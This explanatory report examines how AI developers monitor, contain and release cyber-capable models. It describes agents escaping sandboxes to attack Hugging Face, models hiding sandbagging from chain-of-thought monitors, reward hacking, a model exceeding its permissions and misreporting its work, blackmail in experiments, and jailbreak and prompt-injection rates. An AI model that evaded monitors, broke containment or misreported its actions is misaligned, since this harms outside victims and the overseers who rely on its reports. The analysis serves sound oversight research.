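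Each discovery leaves one fewer flaw, but it also suggests that earlier containment was weaker than OpenAI had believed. The overlap between independent searches gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams each find ten flaws, and five of them are found by both. If every flaw is equally easy to find, the total is about 10 x 10 / 5 = 20. The teams have found 15 different flaws, so about five remain. In practice some flaws are much harder to find than others, which usually makes this estimate too low. If OpenAI and its outside reviewers published how many of their findings overlapped, others could do this calculation with real numbers.

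OpenAI has disclosed less about how it protects model weights. Its August announcement lists "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" without details. Secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description would help a thief, but it leaves the public with little evidence of how well the weights are protected. Encryption protects a stolen copy only if the thief doesn't get the key. Cutting the training cluster off from the internet provides a second defence, because someone who has broken into one machine still needs a way to move the weights out.

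### Monitoring a model as it trains

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, it has monitored every use of Astra that involves tools.

The monitoring begins with activation classifiers, which examine a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). If a classifier detects something suspicious, automated investigators that use more computing power check the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

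OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has breached an important security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. A model could therefore continue for about an hour after detection, even when the process works as intended.

The response took longer in September. OpenAI's monitoring detected the model that had reached the internet, and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI later admitted confusion over whether the run should have stopped. The incident showed that an alert is of limited use unless staff know who must act on it.

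According to the August announcement, monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference that OpenAI monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also makes clear that the figure is not a share of all the company's computing. Suppose running the model takes 60 per cent of the computing in a reinforcement learning run, and updating it takes the other 40. Monitoring all of the model's activity would then add 0.6 x 20 = 12 per cent to the run's computing. With the same number of computers, a 90-day run would take about 11 days longer.

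A more serious limit is that part of the monitoring depends on what the model writes in its chain of thought, so a model that leaves out its intention to cheat is harder to catch. Astra, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, could usually hide its sandbagging from such a monitor when staff told it to. OpenAI has since said that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

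Training can make this problem worse. If the automated graders that score a model's work are given its reasoning, they may penalise the model for mentioning a forbidden plan. The model might then learn to drop the plan, or merely to stop mentioning it. OpenAI therefore recommends withholding the chain of thought from automated graders. Activation classifiers offer some protection if the written reasoning is misleading, because they use the model's internal activity instead, but they may miss kinds of behaviour they weren't designed to detect.

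OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. This would let the defence improve as models become more capable, but the company would then depend on systems with some of the same weaknesses as the models they guard. OpenAI's framework lists collusion with oversight models among the ways a model could undermine its safeguards.

### Evidence of alignment

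OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, partly because reinforcement learning can teach a model to misbehave. Suppose a model has to repair a program, and a grader checks the repair by running tests. If the model changes the tests so that they always pass, and the grader doesn't detect the change, training rewards the model for cheating, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

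The practices OpenAI published in September are meant to keep training from reinforcing such behaviour. Staff and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws, and graders penalise a model that exploits its environment. The company also recommends tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stopping training or testing if the rate passes a set limit. It wants records of agents' actions stored in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them after an incident.

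The most encouraging evidence on Astra comes from a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the cyber test in that incident and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had refused to approve one of its actions.

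This is a large difference, but a model that makes no attempt to break out in 100 independent tests could still have a true rate as high as about 3 per cent. Training also gives a model far more opportunities than a test does. If the model tried to break out in only one in 10,000 tasks, it would make 100 attempts in a run of a million. The tests were also artificial, and Astra often recognises that it is being evaluated. Good results can justify a larger run, but that run would still need containment.

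### Safety cases for training

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases to decide whether the evidence is good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that, since November, every research job that runs an agent has had to be linked to an approved safety case. The requirement therefore covers the large reinforcement learning runs and many smaller jobs.

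The Preparedness Framework shows what such an argument could contain. It lists five claims that could support the conclusion that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm:

- The model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself.
- It consistently applies human values, even in new situations.
- It follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People and AI monitors detect and stop harmful actions.
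- The surrounding system doesn't give it the access it would need.

The developer of a Critical cyber model can no longer argue, as developers could before models like Astra, that a model that tried to break out would probably fail for lack of skill. The safety case has to rest on the model's behaviour, the monitors and the barriers, and the reliability of each is harder to establish than a lack of skill.

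The layers also give less combined protection if they share a weakness. Suppose a model that tries to escape gets through the barriers once in 100 attempts, and the monitors miss one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds unnoticed. But if the model gets through the barriers only when it can also deceive the monitors, one in 100 does. The stronger the model, the more likely it seems that a single ability will defeat several safeguards at once. A good safety case would therefore have to test the layers together against a model that tries to defeat all of them.

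OpenAI doesn't claim to have reached that standard. In September it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. AI models gain new and unexpected abilities with each generation, while aircraft designs change slowly. Requiring a safety case at least makes somebody write down, before a run starts, why it should be safe. Whether the requirement stops a dangerous run depends on how often reviewers reject a case.

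### Anthropic's case for continuing

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The argument for making a pause depend on rivals is that a careful company may increase the danger by stopping. Suppose the overall risk of catastrophe depends on which company has the leading model. In this invented example, a careful company creates a 2 per cent risk if it continues and a 1 per cent risk if it pauses to improve its safeguards. Its main rival would create a 4 per cent risk if it took the lead.

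| Chance that the rival takes the lead during the pause | Average risk if the careful company pauses | Average risk if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 0.8 x 1 + 0.2 x 4 = 1.6% | 2% |
| 1 in 3 | 2/3 x 1 + 1/3 x 4 = 2% | 2% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 x 1 + 0.5 x 4 = 2.5% | 2% |

In this example, a company with a long lead should pause because its rival probably won't catch up, while a company with a short lead should continue. This reasoning is the best justification for Anthropic's condition.

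The result depends on the assumption that the rival is more dangerous. If the rival's model also carried a 2 per cent risk, a pause would lower the average risk unless the rival was certain to take the lead. Companies have an incentive to believe that they are more careful than their competitors, since that belief allows them to continue. If two equally careful companies each believed that the other was reckless, both would keep training at a 2 per cent risk, even though pausing together would have halved it.

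A conditional pledge is also harder for outsiders to enforce. They can check whether a company has stopped training more easily than they can measure its lead, which depends on unreleased models at several companies. OpenAI faced a similar uncertainty when it paused. According to InfoCom, the company says that the pause hurt it competitively and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards when it made the decision.

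In an August 2026 report, Anthropic gave a different reason for not pausing, arguing that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. If a pause is meant to allow time to build safeguards, a company that already has good ones gains little by waiting. But this argument depends on the evidence that the safeguards work, and OpenAI also had safeguards in place before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic argued against a general pause but did stop some of its work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it disclosed that it had suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. This is consistent with its argument, because a company can consider most of its training safe and still find particular environments too risky. But it does mean that Anthropic did not think its existing safeguards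 were sufficient everywhere.

Anthropic later delayed pre-training of its new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incidents. Pre-training is the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The delay was longer than OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses, but it affected a different stage of training, so the lengths are a poor measure of which company was more careful.

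## What keeping a model internal prevents and what it does not

If a developer trains a dangerous model and decides not to release it, customers can't misuse it. But the model still exists, and the developer's staff usually keep working with it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a model that had never been on sale carried out most of the intrusion.

### What "internal" covers

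*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Employees may ask the model occasional questions, hand it part of a project, or let it run a whole project as a colleague would. Much of this work is programming, which may include writing the code to train the model's successor. Sometimes only other AI systems use the model.

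OpenAI counts testing as research, the stage before internal deployment, although testing is also internal in the everyday sense. This classification determines which of the company's reviews apply, but it doesn't change the harm to an outsider whose systems a model attacks during a test.

A released model can also have a more dangerous internal version. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines internal use to include released models if staff have a version with greater abilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. One example is the "helpful-only" version that testers use, which complies with harmful requests.

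Most models stay internal only for a time. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, announced it six weeks later, and then gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The company did not plan a general release, because the model's ability to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities could have accelerated attacks on major browsers and operating systems.

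### The risks that remain

Withholding a model prevents outside customers from misusing it. This is a large gain, because a developer can't vet millions of people, and some of them would look for prompts that get past the model's refusals.

The risk of theft remains, because the weights have to be stored somewhere. Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. That seems right, since a model with millions of users has to run on many more machines. But a model that nobody can buy is a more attractive target, and keeping it internal gives no protection once someone else has a copy.

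Employees and contractors can also misuse the model because of a grievance, for a political cause or on behalf of a foreign government. An employee with access to the helpful-only version doesn't have to get past refusals, as an outside attacker using a released model would.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) points out that an AI agent, like an employee, has authorised access that it can misuse. In research experiments, models have blackmailed people and secretly given themselves wider permissions. Researchers staged many of these situations, so the results show that models can behave this way but not how often they would do so at work.

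Harm can also come from a person and a model together. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares an AI safety exercise with guidance on human insiders from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. It concludes that a person and a model could collaborate, knowingly or not, and that an outsider could manipulate them. For example, a spy could hide instructions in a document that an internal agent reads, and the agent could follow them and send out confidential files. This leak would require neither a disloyal employee nor a model with a harmful aim of its own, and keeping the model off the market would not prevent it.

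### Unreleased models that harmed outsiders

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test of their hacking ability. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's machines, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone knew who was behind it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the incident on 21 July.

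About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate sandboxes, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, describe the aim as getting the answers. Neither account suggests that the agents set out to cause the damage they did to Hugging Face.

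OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack primarily to an internal-only research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that OpenAI had trained this model to be unusually persistent and to work closely with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The lack of safeguards probably mattered more than whether a model had been released. OpenAI had switched off the protections it uses in its commercial products to see how far the models could go, and it relied on the sandbox to contain them.

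Keeping a model internal is supposed to be safer partly because the developer's own staff are watching. By 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, models under test had reached the open internet, and an internal team noticed. The staff had the information they needed to stop the tests, but OpenAI did not act on it in time. The company has since admitted that such early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

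People outside OpenAI had to wait for the company's account. Three days after the disclosure, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing. OpenAI (2026) had promised a technical report and brought in outside advisers, with a board committee overseeing the review. The report appeared on 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure. Three people carried out METR's separate investigation, and Jackson and Ford found its limits more alarming than the incident itself. If a released model had done this, outside researchers could at least have run their own tests on it.

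Anthropic disclosed in late July that Claude models had also escaped their tests and breached three organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* mentions this episode alongside OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and that the faults lay in the set-up of tests going back to April.

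The incidents show that a model can harm people outside the company before it has any customers. Two companies with different models and different tests had the same kind of failure within months, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI. The known damage falls far short of severe harm, and it is unclear how common such failures are because nobody has published how many tests went as planned.

### A company's best system, out of sight

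Stix and colleagues wrote before these incidents and were more worried about slower dangers. One is that AI could speed up AI research until people could no longer oversee it. They assume that better algorithms currently cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. If an internal model raised that yearly gain from threefold to ninefold, the developer would make a normal year's progress in six months. This doubles the speed of progress because the gains multiply, though Stix and colleagues call it tripling the rate. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold yearly gain, with a normal year's progress taking four months.

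The developer would then use each new model to build the next one, so the pace could rise again. A three-month safety review is manageable if a new model arrives each year but not if one arrives every two months. A misaligned model could also make its successors misaligned, or weaken the software meant to detect misalignment, and staff would have less and less time to notice.

The calculation assumes that a shortage of ideas and code is what holds research back. Experiments also need computing power, and a model that writes code faster doesn't produce more chips. OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement, so by the company's own tests, its best-known model had not reached this point in September 2026. But if a model did reach it, outsiders might not know, because software progress doesn't require new data centres that they could see.

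The same secrecy could concentrate power in a few people. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted use of a model that surpasses human experts at persuasion, strategy and hacking. Today, someone who wants to abuse a company's power needs employees to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse, leave a record or talk to a journalist. A model might do the same work without objecting. In the worst case, the group could use the model to take control of a government.

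This scenario requires a long chain of events, including a large lead over rivals and a model that reliably obeys a few people, and the primer gives no probability for it. A small version of one step has already happened. For a time in early 2025, xAI's Grok 3 ran with an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which an xAI engineer seemed to confirm. Outsiders could discover the instruction because Grok was a public product, but only the company's own staff could find a similar instruction in a purely internal model.

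Stix and colleagues also argue that companies might stop selling their best models to keep competitors from using them. The evidence for this is weak so far. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after designating it Critical. But the incentive to withhold models will grow if they become more valuable as researchers than as products.

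### The comparison with dangerous germs

Other industries have rules for dangerous products that apply before anyone sells them. In the United States, an organisation must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before it may possess certain agents, such as the Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes anthrax. It must submit plans for security, biological safety and accident response, and the Attorney General carries out a security risk assessment. The rules apply whether or not the laboratory intends to sell anything, because possessing the agent is already dangerous.

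Stix and colleagues think AI needs the same principle, and it fits well because a critical model, like a dangerous germ, can cause harm while its owner is only studying it. But regulators can list known germs in advance, whereas a developer learns what a model can do only by training and testing it. An AI rule would therefore have to apply to companies, or to training runs that seem likely to produce a dangerous model. Theft is also harder to notice. A laboratory can count its vials to check whether any are missing, but a thief who copies a model file leaves the original in place.

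The primer recommends that developers test a model for scheming before their own staff use it. Scheming means secretly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. The developer would also write down who may use the model and for what. One team would run the tests, and a separate board, preferably of outside experts, would decide whether internal use could begin. The developer would share the test results with selected government agencies and prepare joint emergency plans with them. Most of these measures would apply only after tests found a dangerous ability.

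The proposal's weak point is its outside board, which the company appoints and can usually overrule or replace. Stix and colleagues concede this and suggest that government officials could take over the board's role for more dangerous models. Since they wrote, laws in California and New York have begun to address internal use.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues wrote their proposal partly to give those laws more substance. They want developers to report regularly on the risks of internal use from two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own and a human insider. For each threat, the developer would give evidence about means (the ability to cause harm and hide it), motive (the inclination to do so) and opportunity (the chance to do it undetected). The UK guidance on human insiders uses almost the same three factors, so security staff would find the method familiar.

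For example, a developer might decide that a model is too good at hacking to sell, and instead have its 400 engineers use it as a coding agent. The agent could run commands and edit the company's code, including the software that trains and monitors other models. The table gives examples of the evidence that a report on this model would need.

| Factor | The model acting alone | An employee misusing the model |
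|---|---|---|
| Means | Hacking tests, and tests of whether it can hide its reasoning | How much more it helps with an attack than models already on sale |
| Motive | Its conduct when it appears to be unwatched, and any record of cheating on tasks | Background checks and past breaches of security rules |
| Opportunity | Whether it can change code without review or widen its own permissions | How many people can use each version, and whether anyone checks the logs |

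The developer can't argue that the model lacks the means to cause harm, because the model's hacking skill is the reason it wasn't released. Delaney and colleagues expect this argument to fail for more and more models as their abilities improve.

Evidence about a model's motives is hard to interpret, because the model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Developers can also accidentally spoil this evidence by training a model on its written reasoning, which can teach it to leave out suspicious thoughts. Anthropic made this mistake at least twice, and was unsure how much one of these mistakes had affected Mythos Preview.

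For now, the developer would have to rely mostly on limiting the agents' opportunities to do harm, and doing that thoroughly takes a lot of labor. Suppose the agents propose 5,000 code changes a day and a careful human review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing every change would take 1,250 hours a day, or about 156 full-time reviewers. The developer would probably use an AI monitor to read the changes and pass only the suspicious ones to people.

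Suppose the monitor catches 95 per cent of sabotage attempts, and the model makes 20. If the misses are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one attempt gets through. A monitor that caught 99 per cent would reduce this to 18 per cent. But if the developer kept the first monitor and withdrew the model the first time it was caught, the chance would be only 5 per cent, because the model would have to succeed on its first attempt. Acting on the first warning therefore protects the developer more than improving the monitor does. In May, OpenAI did not act on the first warning.

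Under the proposal, a developer should write a new safety case after a serious, unforeseen incident, and deliver it within 14 days if the incident has undermined the old one. If OpenAI had followed this rule after 26 May, a new safety case would have been due by 9 June, a month before the attack. The rule would have helped only if staff had recognised how serious the May incident was. Delaney and colleagues also want a report every three months, because internal models change in small steps that can add up to a large change in risk.

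One proposal is for developers to send the information about human insiders to regulators confidentially, since a detailed account of the defences would help someone planning to get past them. This is reasonable, but the public would have to trust regulators to understand the information.

The proposal's safety standard is open to question. A developer would only have to show that internal use isn't meaningfully riskier than the AI models and other tools already available to the public. The imaginary coding model would struggle to meet this standard because it is better at hacking than anything on sale, and the safeguards would have to make up the whole difference. If a rival then released an equally capable model, the developer could justify the same internal use much more easily, even though its own security had not improved.

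The proposal also leaves out accidents. If the coding agent deleted a month of safety records because it misunderstood an instruction, the report would not have to cover the deletion. It would have to cover the Hugging Face attack, even though the agents were apparently not malicious, because Delaney and colleagues count cheating for a higher score as evidence of motive.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but abandoned the plan in late September. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met the company's safety standards. *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* (Mediafax) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and gave no new release date.

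OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests. The model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission it needed, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Mediafax adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had already designated as Critical in cybersecurity, so the Critical label does not reliably predict which models a developer will withhold.

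The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles and also stay within its permissions. The Hugging Face incident involved a similar problem, because a model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent led the attack. An agent that treats access restrictions as obstacles to overcome may be both better at its job and more dangerous.

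Withholding the model protects customers from this behaviour but does not correct it. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, which could help shape later versions of GPT-6. Keeping the model as a base for further training makes commercial sense because most of the expensive work is done, and the bad behaviour may have come from a late stage of training that staff can repeat. But a later version could inherit the fault or learn to hide it, so staff would need to test that version for the original behaviour in situations that were not part of its training.

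It is unclear from the published reports how much OpenAI's own staff continued to use GPT-6.1 Astra. This matters because an agent that exceeds its permissions could do more damage inside the company than in a customer's account. A customer's agent might send an email it shouldn't have sent, while an internal agent might change the code that trains the next model and then describe the change incorrectly. Jain said the company holds the models it gives to users to an extremely high standard of safety and alignment. The standard for internal use should be at least as high for this kind of fault.

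### What secure holding takes

The best-known scale for protecting weights comes from the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) describes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who take an opportunity but invest little in one target |
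| 3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by those agencies |

Developers mostly claim protection towards the lower end of this scale. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for its biological and cyber thresholds and level 4 for a model that could automate AI research, but recommending a level is not the same as claiming to have reached it. Anthropic, which uses its own scale, acknowledged in February 2026 that its ASL-3 security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders and that defending against them would take more investment than it had made. Delaney and colleagues take this to include employees who work with a foreign intelligence service, and a government that wanted the weights could try to recruit an employee.

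The attackers in this table are people, some of them insiders. A Critical cyber model also starts inside the developer's network, often with permission to run code, so the developer has to protect the weights from the model as well as from thieves. Defences designed to stop people may help less against an agent that can find zero-days and runs on the same network as the weights.

Limiting staff access reduces the risk from insiders fairly predictably. Suppose each person has a one in 10,000 chance per year of becoming willing to steal a model. If 1,000 people can reach the weights, the chance that at least one of them becomes willing is about 10 per cent a year. With 20 people, it is 0.2 per cent. Most staff don't need access to the weights, since they can send requests to the model without being able to copy it.

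A developer can also limit how fast data leaves its systems. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief can copy them in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second. At one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days, which gives security staff a chance to notice. A speed limit doesn't stop someone who can carry out a disk, so developers also need physical security and a rule that sensitive actions require two people.

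If only a few executives and researchers can use a developer's most capable model, fewer people can steal it, but fewer can notice if that group abuses it. The developer can reduce this problem by having other staff, and ideally someone outside the company, read usage logs that the group cannot alter.

Somebody has to decide that the model is safe enough before internal use begins. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review that included checks for sandbagging. A review of that length can catch obvious problems but would have been too short to cover all of GPT-6 Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser. The developer therefore has to start with narrow permissions and widen them as results from longer tests come in. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees how company leaders act on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

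### The costs of withholding

Keeping a model internal costs a company revenue, and how much depends on what else it sells. OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra at fairly low cost because customers could still pay for GPT-6 Astra. A company whose only competitive model was too dangerous to sell would lose far more, and would be under more pressure to decide that the model was safe.

Withholding a model also reduces outside testing. Irregular and Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra around its release, and after a launch many more people try to make a model misbehave. Delaney and colleagues point out that a model that never leaves the company may get no outside testing at all. The developer also has less reason to pay for safeguards, because no customer will complain and its reputation is less at risk.

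Defenders also lose a tool when a model stays internal, though the developer can make up for part of this. OpenAI's specialists used Astra to find flaws in widely used software and reported them to the maintainers, which they could have done without releasing the model. But the developer then chooses which software to examine, and it will probably pick popular browsers before a small hospital's booking system. After the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for full details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Such help would let defenders set some of the priorities themselves.

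### The safest setting or the least supervised one

There is a good argument that a dangerous model is safest inside the company that made it. The users are few and known, and the developer can record everything they do and switch the model off without breaking anyone's product. The developer can also find problems early. In July 2026 OpenAI reported on a new model it had used internally for long tasks. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways out. OpenAI could use this finding to improve its tests and safeguards before giving more people access.

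The opposite argument is that internal use gets the least supervision. Staff may have turned off the model's refusals, the model may have access to the company's most sensitive systems, and outsiders learn of a failure only when the company or a victim reports it. Stix and colleagues said in 2025 that their account of weak internal safeguards was partly speculative because companies had published so little. The Hugging Face incident has since provided a clear example.

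These arguments mostly concern different dangers. Moving a model from public to internal use replaces millions of strangers, who have narrow access, with a few hundred employees, but the model itself may then have very wide access. This helps if the main worry is that criminals will ask the model for help. If the main worry is that the model will ignore its limits, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did, the move makes things worse unless the developer also restricts what the model can reach.

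A Critical cyber model could be misused by customers, or it could cause harm while its developer runs it internally. Judging by the incidents of 2026, developers seem to have taken more care over misuse by customers, since they built refusals and monitoring for customers and then ran the same models without them in tests. It would be easy to restore those protections in any test that doesn't require turning them off. Letting outside reviewers see the model's permissions and logs would be harder for companies to accept, because the reviewers would learn company secrets, but it would provide some of the scrutiny that a release normally brings without giving the public the model.

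## When and how a critical-capability model can be released

OpenAI can release a Critical model without removing its dangerous ability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025, it noted that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. GPT-6 Astra could go on sale two days after its designation, still able to find and exploit zero-days, because OpenAI judged that refusals, monitoring and access limits would keep that ability from causing severe harm.

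A practical reason for this rule is that attackers and the people who repair flaws use the same skill to find them, and that skill overlaps with ordinary programming. Removing it would take away much of what makes the model useful. But if the skill stays, safety depends on barriers that some people will try to get past.

### How OpenAI judges a release

Before a release, staff list the plausible ways the model could lead to severe harm. For each, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a level it has to reach. They put the results in a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of residual risk and any notable limits of the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose different conditions, such as a smaller group of users.

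OpenAI describes three claims that could show malicious users won't cause severe harm with a model: that they can't get dangerous help from it, that monitors will stop them in time, and that only trustworthy people have access. One claim can be enough for a particular route to harm, so a version that only vetted security researchers can use may refuse less. Staff can test the claims by measuring, for example, how quickly the company fixes a newly discovered weakness or how many accounts a tester can open without detection.

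The advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create, so safeguards that would be insufficient for the first model of its kind could be sufficient for the fifth.

OpenAI kept the full report on Astra internal because parts of it would help attackers, but it published a summary. Staff planned for three catastrophes: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences". The last could cost far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the company seems to have planned for somewhat smaller disasters too.

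The table arranges some of the published evidence on Astra by route to harm.

| Route to harm | Main safeguards | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider asks Astra for an attack | Refusals, and monitors that block dangerous answers | The model alone refused 91.5% of requests in a test | Someone finds a new way past both |
| A user splits an attack into harmless-looking steps | Monitoring across conversations, account restrictions and bans | Astra resisted long, adaptive conversations better than earlier models | The user spreads the steps over several accounts |
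| A vetted defender misuses the model, or a criminal takes over the defender's account | Identity checks, stronger account security and continued monitoring | Even with extra access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a set of advanced cyber requests | The criminal uses the exploit help that defenders are allowed |
| Astra attacks something without a request | Alignment training, and a monitor that can stop the task | Astra left decoy targets alone in OpenAI's tests | The monitor reacts after the damage |

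OpenAI judged from such evidence as a whole that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. The published figures, even taken together, do not give a probability of severe harm.

### What happens to a dangerous request

Suppose someone without special access asks Astra to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write an attack. OpenAI has trained the model to refuse. If Astra starts to answer anyway, a fast classifier detects that the conversation is about cybersecurity and passes it to a second AI model. The second model checks the answer against OpenAI's rules and can block it.

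In some higher-risk uses, activation classifiers also run while the model writes. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the output to the user and runs a separate check.

OpenAI also looks at activity across the whole account. A person who keeps asking for help with chained exploits may get a version of Astra that refuses most requests with both defensive and offensive uses. OpenAI can also suspend the account. Looking at the whole account matters because an attacker can divide a forbidden task into steps that each look like ordinary programming, and a monitor that sees only one step could easily miss the attack.

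OpenAI warned two days before the launch that its checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. To reduce misuse, it accepted more of these errors than it ultimately wants.

### What a 91.5 per cent refusal rate means

In tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is real, but the comparison probably exaggerates it. OpenAI used AI models to write the prompts and instructed them to defeat its earlier models, so Sol was likely to do badly. Astra's score is more convincing because half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to create training data.

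OpenAI tested the model without its monitors, so the remaining 8.5 per cent is not the share of attacks that would succeed against the product. It also understates a determined attacker's chance of getting past the refusals, because attackers can try again. If each new wording had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding within ten tries and 90 per cent within 26. One success may be enough, because some jailbreaks work for many requests and people can share them.

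Testers should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets. The security company Gray Swan did this when it tested whether instructions hidden in documents or web pages could take control of Astra. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate of the attacks was 8.5 per cent against Astra and 27 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5 per cent figure matches the remainder in the jailbreak test only by coincidence.

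The monitors reduce the danger most if they catch the requests that the model misses. Suppose they block 95 per cent of harmful answers. If their failures are unrelated to the model's, they miss 5 per cent of the 8.5 per cent of attempts that get past the model, so about 0.4 per cent of all attempts succeed. But a prompt that disguises an attack as routine debugging may get past both the model and the monitors for the same reason. If the monitors miss half of the attempts that get past the model, about 4 per cent of all attempts succeed, ten times as many.

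Banning accounts limits the number of attempts. If each attempt has a probability *s* of success and a probability *b* of getting the user banned, the chance of success before a ban is:

*s* / (*s* + *b*)

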